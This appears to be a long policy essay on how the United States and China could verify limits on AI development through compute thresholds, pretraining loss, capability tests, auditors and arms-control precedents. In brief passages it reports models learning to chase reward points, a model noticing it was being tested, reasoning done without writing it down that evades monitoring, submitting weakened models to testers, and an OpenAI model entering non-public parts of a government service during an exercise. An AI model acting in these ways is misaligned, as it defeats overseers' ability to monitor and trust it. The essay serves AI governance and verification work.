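Recomputation has had less testing. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers invented ways to fake the record of a training run, then found tests that exposed the fakes. The experiments were limited, and someone might still invent a fake that passes. In a draft, Cankaya invites criticism of the complete system of taps, hashes and sealed rooms on paper before attackers try a prototype in a laboratory. After a workshop of about 40 people, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that technical demonstrations were still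 at an early stage.

A red team also can't fully reproduce what a government could do, because a government could build a copy of the system and practice in secret until an attack worked reliably. To address this, Cankaya proposes using several kinds of monitoring, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them on every attempt.

The claim that no large undeclared data center exists has the least experimental support. Baker and colleagues based their assessment on published research and 18 expert interviews. A better test would resemble the British-Norwegian exercises with a mock bomb. One team would try to hide a few thousand chips, and the other would look for them using sales records, satellite images and interviews.

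## Which quantity should an AI agreement limit?

Governments worry about what AI models can do, such as breaking into computer networks or designing their own successors. An agreement that limits training compute uses the amount of computing as a proxy for those abilities, much as SALT II counted launchers because nobody could see the warheads. Even inspectors who found every chip and counted every operation would know only how much computing a country had done. If the size of a training run stops predicting how dangerous the model is, the limit could fail to protect either side even when both can prove they are complying.

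### Why compute, and why the proxy is weakening

For years, more training compute produced better models so reliably that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Compute is also convenient to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can estimate it without seeing the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define frontier models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves").

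Better algorithms make compute a weaker proxy for a model's ability because they achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow steadily stronger models.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes total training compute an even weaker measure of a model's ability. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers set it problems and reward good answers. An operation used for RL can add more or less ability than one used for pretraining, but a simple total counts them equally. Models also use compute after training, whenever people run them. A model that writes 100,000 words of reasoning before it answers does very roughly 100 times as much computation as one that writes 1,000,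 and the training total includes none of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far less, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss capable models and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under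 10²⁶ FLOPs to train").

A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to verify. The 20,000 diverted chips would need 145 days for a run of 10^26 operations but only about two weeks for one of 10^25.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy but says it still has advantages many alternatives lack. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. His reasoning supports limiting a country's total computing for AI development instead of the size of any single training run. A limit on the total would slow progress without capping how capable a model may become.

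### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different quantity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in short chunks called tokens, and the loss is

loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is

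−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale (e raised to the power of the loss), so Pachocki calls his figures log-perplexity.

On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. His main reason for using loss is that a test of known skills can't detect a skill nobody has thought to test. Most tests also become too easy within a few years, whereas researchers have found loss useful since GPT-2.

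He proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to the method they use now, reading a model's written reasoning. He named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out.

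The idea has some history in China too. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed studying new abilities through pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They worked at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, so at least the concept would not be new to Beijing.

Models from two laboratories are hard to compare by loss per token because the laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another has a loss of 1.0 and its tokens average 5 bytes. Both have a loss of 0.2 per byte, so they predict equally well even though the second looks worse. According to the newsletter thezvi, Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test data, with permission, and reported 0.819 for its own model. OpenAI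 is unlikely to send its internal code to a Chinese laboratory, so two governments would need a neutral test set and a common unit such as loss per byte.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Reducing a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only 17% if it were 0.4. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparison.

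### Kaplan's answer

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. His best example uses OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. IT之家 and 机器之心 both reported the figures:

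| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, meaning they predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering, which does not change the underlying model's loss. An agreement that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

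OpenAI can't fully check these scores. Anthropic's index rests mostly on internal tests, and its results are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group. But public data support the general point. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index starts rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

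Pachocki had conceded that loss misses such gains, which is presumably why he also wanted other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. They disagree more about whether a binding limit should be based on loss than about what loss measures.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. Companies normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. They could change how they finish pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model knows. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the deception would cost almost nothing. Kaplan argues that a company could get a low score on capability tests only by selling a worse product or lying, and that auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

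This works better for companies than for governments. A state that builds a model for its own intelligence service has no customers to disappoint, so it could submit a weakened copy for testing while using the real one.

He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more RL on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL exercises, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase points or misbehave. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. Their misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which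 makes it harder to monitor. Pachocki wants to limit this danger most.

### What could a rival check?

Pachocki and Kaplan were mainly discussing rules for companies, which can invite auditors in. An agreement between the United States and China needs a quantity that each side can check in the other's laboratories.

| Measure | Can a rival observe it? | Can a cheater game it? | Does it track the danger? |
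|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, by counting chips and timing runs | Yes, by hiding chips or splitting runs | Less as algorithms improve |
| Pretraining loss | Only with access to the model before RL | Yes, cheaply | Partly; it misses RL and longer reasoning |
| Capability tests | Only with access to the finished model | Yes, by submitting a weakened model | Well, for the skills tested |
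| Speed of AI-driven research | Only with internal records and interviews | Yes, by choosing which records to show | Closely, if the fear is runaway self-improvement |

Compute is the least accurate indicator of danger among the four quantities, but it is the only one that a rival can even partly observe from outside the laboratory. It is therefore the most practical quantity for a first agreement, provided that the two sides can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. They would have to agree on how much to lower it, using evidence from the measures in the other rows.

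Capability tests are also hard to use as a limit, because a limit requires showing that a model *can't* do something, and a failed test shows only that it didn't. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how models mastered tests that had been extremely hard a year earlier, and a test that every model passes can't measure how much further each could go. Open-ended measures are less precise. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take a person. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that the estimate for one model was 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66. If a treaty had set the limit at 24 hours, the United States and China could have accepted that result and still disagreed about whether the model was legal.

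A fixed waiting period might be easier to check than an ability level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that companies not use a new model for research on stronger AI during the first 14 days after training. He also suggested an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development"). The recomputation systems being developed could, if they work, show which model a data center ran on a given day. The purpose of the work would be harder to show, since an engineer may ask for the same code for a safety test or for a more powerful model. A ban on all use during the wait, except for a declared list of tests, would be cruder but much easier to verify.

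Amodei also wants resident auditors, independent experts with the same access as employees. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he took the idea from banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting resident auditors. Auditors gather evidence, so an agreement would still have to specify what they should measure. American auditors would do little to reassure Beijing, and neither company is likely to give a Chinese official an employee's access.

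### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic showed that outsiders with good access can learn a lot but pass on little of it. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes.

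METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Test scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. An agreement that covered only the size of training runs would have missed this acceleration.

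The result depended heavily on method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier staff survey.

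METR's readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster.

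He has a point, but the confidential evidence did matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version called it "plausible" that the company had passed that mark. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without access to the private report, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring version.

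METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. An American reader who knows METR's record may take its word for the rest. A Chinese official has much less reason to, and can't check the removed evidence, just as Beijing can't check any secret intelligence behind the American accusation about Lop Nur.

Redaction is also harder to avoid here than it was for missiles. A rival can't learn how to build a missile from the number in a field, so the superpowers could exchange such figures fairly safely. But evidence of why a laboratory's research is speeding up may help a rival speed up its own.

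## Must the United States and China agree on evidence first?

METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions because its review was voluntary. A treaty between the United States and China would need evidence that each government could demand from the other country's laboratories. Even so, an agreement to monitor AI computing might work before both governments accept the same evidence of compliance.

Accepting the same evidence can mean agreeing only on which data to collect and how to process them. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for seismology and left each government to draw its own conclusions. Accepting the same evidence can also mean agreeing on which result would prove a violation.

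For an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably have to agree in advance on the test and on what a failure meant. Seismologists who doubt a finding can go back to the recordings, as they have with the 2020 tremor near Lop Nur. But under Cankaya's design for rerunning AI workloads, the recordings stay in the inspected country. An American analyst who doubted a verdict from a Chinese data center would have only hashes and a one-word answer, and would need China's help to repeat the check.

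Governments could settle these questions before they negotiate, before they sign, or before their first dispute. Washington and Moscow tried several arrangements:

| Agreement | When the two sides settled the evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | Partly, before negotiating | The talks failed over inspections |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Never; each relied on its own sensors | Still in force |
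| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Mostly before signing | A six-year dispute over one radar |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | In 1990, 16 years after signing | A long dispute over yields, though both governments said they observed the limit |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Before signing | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001 |

Rivals don't have to agree on evidence before they negotiate, and doing so doesn't guarantee success. Scientists from both sides agreed in 1958, at least in outline, and the test-ban talks still failed. When missile talks opened in 1969, no treaty protected the satellites that would check the limits. The negotiators wrote that protection into the ABM Treaty three years later. Negotiating can even make agreement on evidence easier, because a government that gives up some secrecy can ask for something in return.

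### The case for settling it before signing

The failure to agree on a comprehensive test ban in early 1963 is good evidence that some treaties need agreed methods before anyone signs. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, and neither number came from a calculation that both sides accepted. Governments that signed with a question still open often had to argue about it later. They signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before they could measure each other's yields, and they signed the 1996 test ban without defining a nuclear explosion.

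A long dispute over evidence would damage an agreement on AI more than it damaged the limit on nuclear tests. The dispute over Soviet yields lasted about 14 years, long enough for the owner of 100,000 chips to finish about 175 training runs of 10^26 operations, at 29 days each. A nuclear test slightly above 150 kt changed little, but a forbidden AI model would be ready to use and copy as soon as its training ended.

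### Treaties that managed without it

The United States and the Soviet Union kept some treaties that each side checked alone, including the 1963 test ban and SALT. But both agreements limited things that sensors could observe from outside the other country, and SALT also depended on a small agreement about evidence, that neither side would interfere with the other's monitoring satellites.

An AI agreement could copy this approach by limiting only large data centers. Suppose it banned any site that draws more than 100 megawatts. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting a center with 100,000 chips, which draws about 140 megawatts. Its owner could instead build five sites that each have 20,000 chips and draw 28 megawatts, and stay within the rule. If fast connections let the five sites train one model together, the country would lose little. National sensors could therefore support a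 crude limit on construction but not a limit on training runs.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a different precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it first and settled the evidence later. They could wait partly because misjudging the yield of one test by a factor of two did not threaten either country. An AI agreement could likewise begin with a generous limit and a joint calibration modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would train a model of known size in one of its own data centers while the other measured the training time, power use and network traffic.

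Such a calibration would be less reliable than the nuclear one because a data center's operator can change how the chips run after the test, while the rock under Semipalatinsk could not change. Engineers who deliberately ran their chips at 30% utilization during the calibration and at 50% afterward would gain about 16 days of unaccounted-for chip time on every run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors would therefore also need to rerun samples of the work, and they would still need an agreed method for doing so.

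The Krasnoyarsk radar suggests a more basic objection, that wanting an agreement may matter more than how compliance is verified. Moscow had the evidence for years but admitted the violation only when Gorbachev wanted a missile treaty. By the same reasoning, two governments that badly wanted to restrain AI might accept imperfect evidence, while two that didn't would reject even excellent evidence.

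This is largely right about when governments compromise, but wanting a treaty does not guarantee a safe way to check it. Coe and Vaynman's model shows that any inspection good enough to catch cheating may also reveal too much about the inspected country. Better inspection methods can give governments more options, and a government that knows of no workable method has less reason to propose a limit.

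For AI, the most defensible version of the claim is that the rivals must agree on evidence before their first dispute. That dispute could come on the first day, since thousands of automated checks could produce a few false alarms. Before the limits took effect, the two sides would therefore need to settle which chips to count, whose instruments to use and how to investigate a failed check. They could still sign the treaty earlier, provided it postponed the limits until joint trials had measured how often the instruments went wrong.

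### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have begun to discuss AI, but they have announced no limit on computing and no plan to monitor it. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, supported putting AI on the agenda because the newest models had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same. It also said that skepticism about such talks was appropriate.

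At a second summit, in Washington in September, the presidents established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The two official announcements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the dialogue. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

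Neither president had promised much beforehand. Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". War on the Rocks (2026) classes the result as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings) because it includes no verification or enforcement. The result is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than the test ban they signed that summer.

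Even an alert system needs some agreement about evidence. As of mid-November, public documents did not specify what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article mentions a possible test case, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. An American official could not determine from anything the two governments have published whether to report such an event to Beijing.

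Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue for the United States and China. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the announced topic closest to the technical questions a treaty would raise, but China's public summary did not list it. The two sides set their next exchange for 27 November and prepared for it within their trade consultations, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Trade officials can negotiate over chips, but a serious discussion of verification would also need engineers, much as the test-ban talks needed seismologists.

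The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide which operations were "major" and how much human involvement was enough.

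### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

Two scholars had tried to address some of these gaps before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their recommendations. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems by itself.

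Jiang also wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This would avoid the kind of gap the 1996 test ban left. A shared definition would still not let either government check what happens inside the other's command systems.

He proposes a military hotline for AI incidents too. One government could tell the other that an attack was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The other side would have only minutes to decide whether to believe this without proof. The message also might not get through, since Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing hotline during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until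 the top leaders have chosen a response, which can take days.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to consider them, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, whose formal responsibilities include AI. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for AI.

### Chinese objections

Chinese officials have objected to one possible source of evidence, tracking features inside American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

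The lawmakers wanted to stop smuggling, not verify a treaty, and only Chinese and other foreign buyers would have been monitored. Under a treaty, the United States would have to accept the same checks. But Beijing would still worry about an instrument designed by an American company, which is a good reason to prefer network taps and computers that each side supplies for itself.

An inventory of chips creates another difficulty, even if both sides trust the equipment. China would have to declare every covered chip, including any that its companies had obtained in breach of American export rules. An honest declaration could help Washington enforce those rules. The treaty would probably need to prohibit this use of the data, or China would have a strong reason to leave such chips off its list.

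Meanwhile, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on 16 November by limiting remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries opposed the move, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Beijing says AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

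That is a fair description of the American position. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. A freeze at current levels would preserve this gap, so Beijing could reject a freeze even if it accepted every method for checking one. Equal ceilings would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would have to give up its lead. The same *Global Times* article calls three-way nuclear talks unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Chinese negotiators could easily make a similar argument about chips.

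Several prominent Chinese experts also rejected slowing AI down at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI") summarizes their views. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua said that AI systems had already begun to help improve themselves, but he also opposed slowing development in response.

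All three favored working with the United States on safety. Their proposals mostly concern how models behave, so inspectors would need tests and incident records more than chip counts. An American delegation that arrived with a finished plan for measuring compute might find that its Chinese counterparts wanted to regulate model behavior instead. Fudan University (2026) was hopeful about the longer term and thought the May summit had helped make the two governments' discussion of AI more practical.

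### Building the tools before the treaty

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI, according to Amodo, the engineering firm building one of the pilot systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe the appeal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* as an open letter by company employees who wanted governments to control the pace of frontier AI.

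Amodo argues that engineers should begin before governments agree on a treaty, and cites Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models. The company gives three examples of claims that its tools might one day prove:

1. A group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.
2. The model in use is one that has passed certain tests.
3. A training run is following the agreed code and data.

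It also asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. VELA's scientists had an easier job because everyone knew they were looking for nuclear explosions. An AI verification program could work on basic parts such as network taps without choosing a treaty, but it couldn't finish a system for checking a rule until that rule was written.

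VELA mainly helped Americans judge what they could detect, while the Joint Verification Experiment let the United States and the Soviet Union each measure an explosion on the other's territory. An American research program modeled on VELA could produce better instruments and publish their designs, but Chinese engineers would still want to test the instruments, and probably to build their own.

Fist and colleagues are more cautious about the goal because they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They recommend steps that would be useful either way, including speeding up work on verification technology and preparing for diplomacy. If a slowdown became necessary, they would first set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work.

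They would also extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. This could work, since the Soviet Union made concessions when it wanted something from Washington. But it could also convince Beijing that the verification research serves the same purpose as the chip controls. Keeping some of the research separate from export enforcement, and open to Chinese scientists, would give Beijing less reason to suspect this.

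A first exchange could avoid the most sensitive evidence. Fist and colleagues think most or all leading companies in both countries already understand the general measurements of AI progress, so publishing them would not change the balance. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hinder this. In his 2023 study, Baker recommended that governments build an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly if they later found the political will.

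### Controlling production instead

A proposal published in October 2026 for a "hardwired pause" would limit chip production, which would avoid much of the argument over how owners use their chips. The evidence should be simpler, because advanced chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips that leave them without learning what any customer computes.

But halting production would leave existing chips running, and better algorithms would let their owners train stronger models on them every year. The two sides would still need to monitor how those chips were used, unless they accepted slower growth instead of a firm limit.

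Inspectors would also have to visit the factories, and the most important ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and Taipei rejects that claim, so even a dispute over who should invite the inspectors could stop the talks. China is also building its own chip industry, and Trump has acknowledged that if the United States refuses to supply advanced chips, China will develop them itself. Production limits would have to cover China's factories, and the incentive to build them secretly would grow as the limits tightened.

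### Those who expect no deal

War on the Rocks doubts that the great powers will accept any binding limit on AI soon. New START has expired without a replacement, AI has many civilian uses, and governments don't yet know how much military advantage it will bring. A country that thinks it might win has little reason to limit itself, and Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins". At the summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

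Other analysts think Beijing would rather keep talking than reach an agreement. After Shenzhen, the two governments promised an action plan for their relationship, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline. bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, as saying that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". American officials who reject new limits also benefit from the delay.

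These are good reasons not to expect a treaty soon, but weaker reasons to postpone the technical work. Few people in 1983 would have predicted that Moscow would let American inspectors stand outside a missile factory five years later. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated that governments would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data center computing. If the research starts only after both governments decide they want a limit, they may have to sign one they can't check or wait so long that the models they feared already exist.
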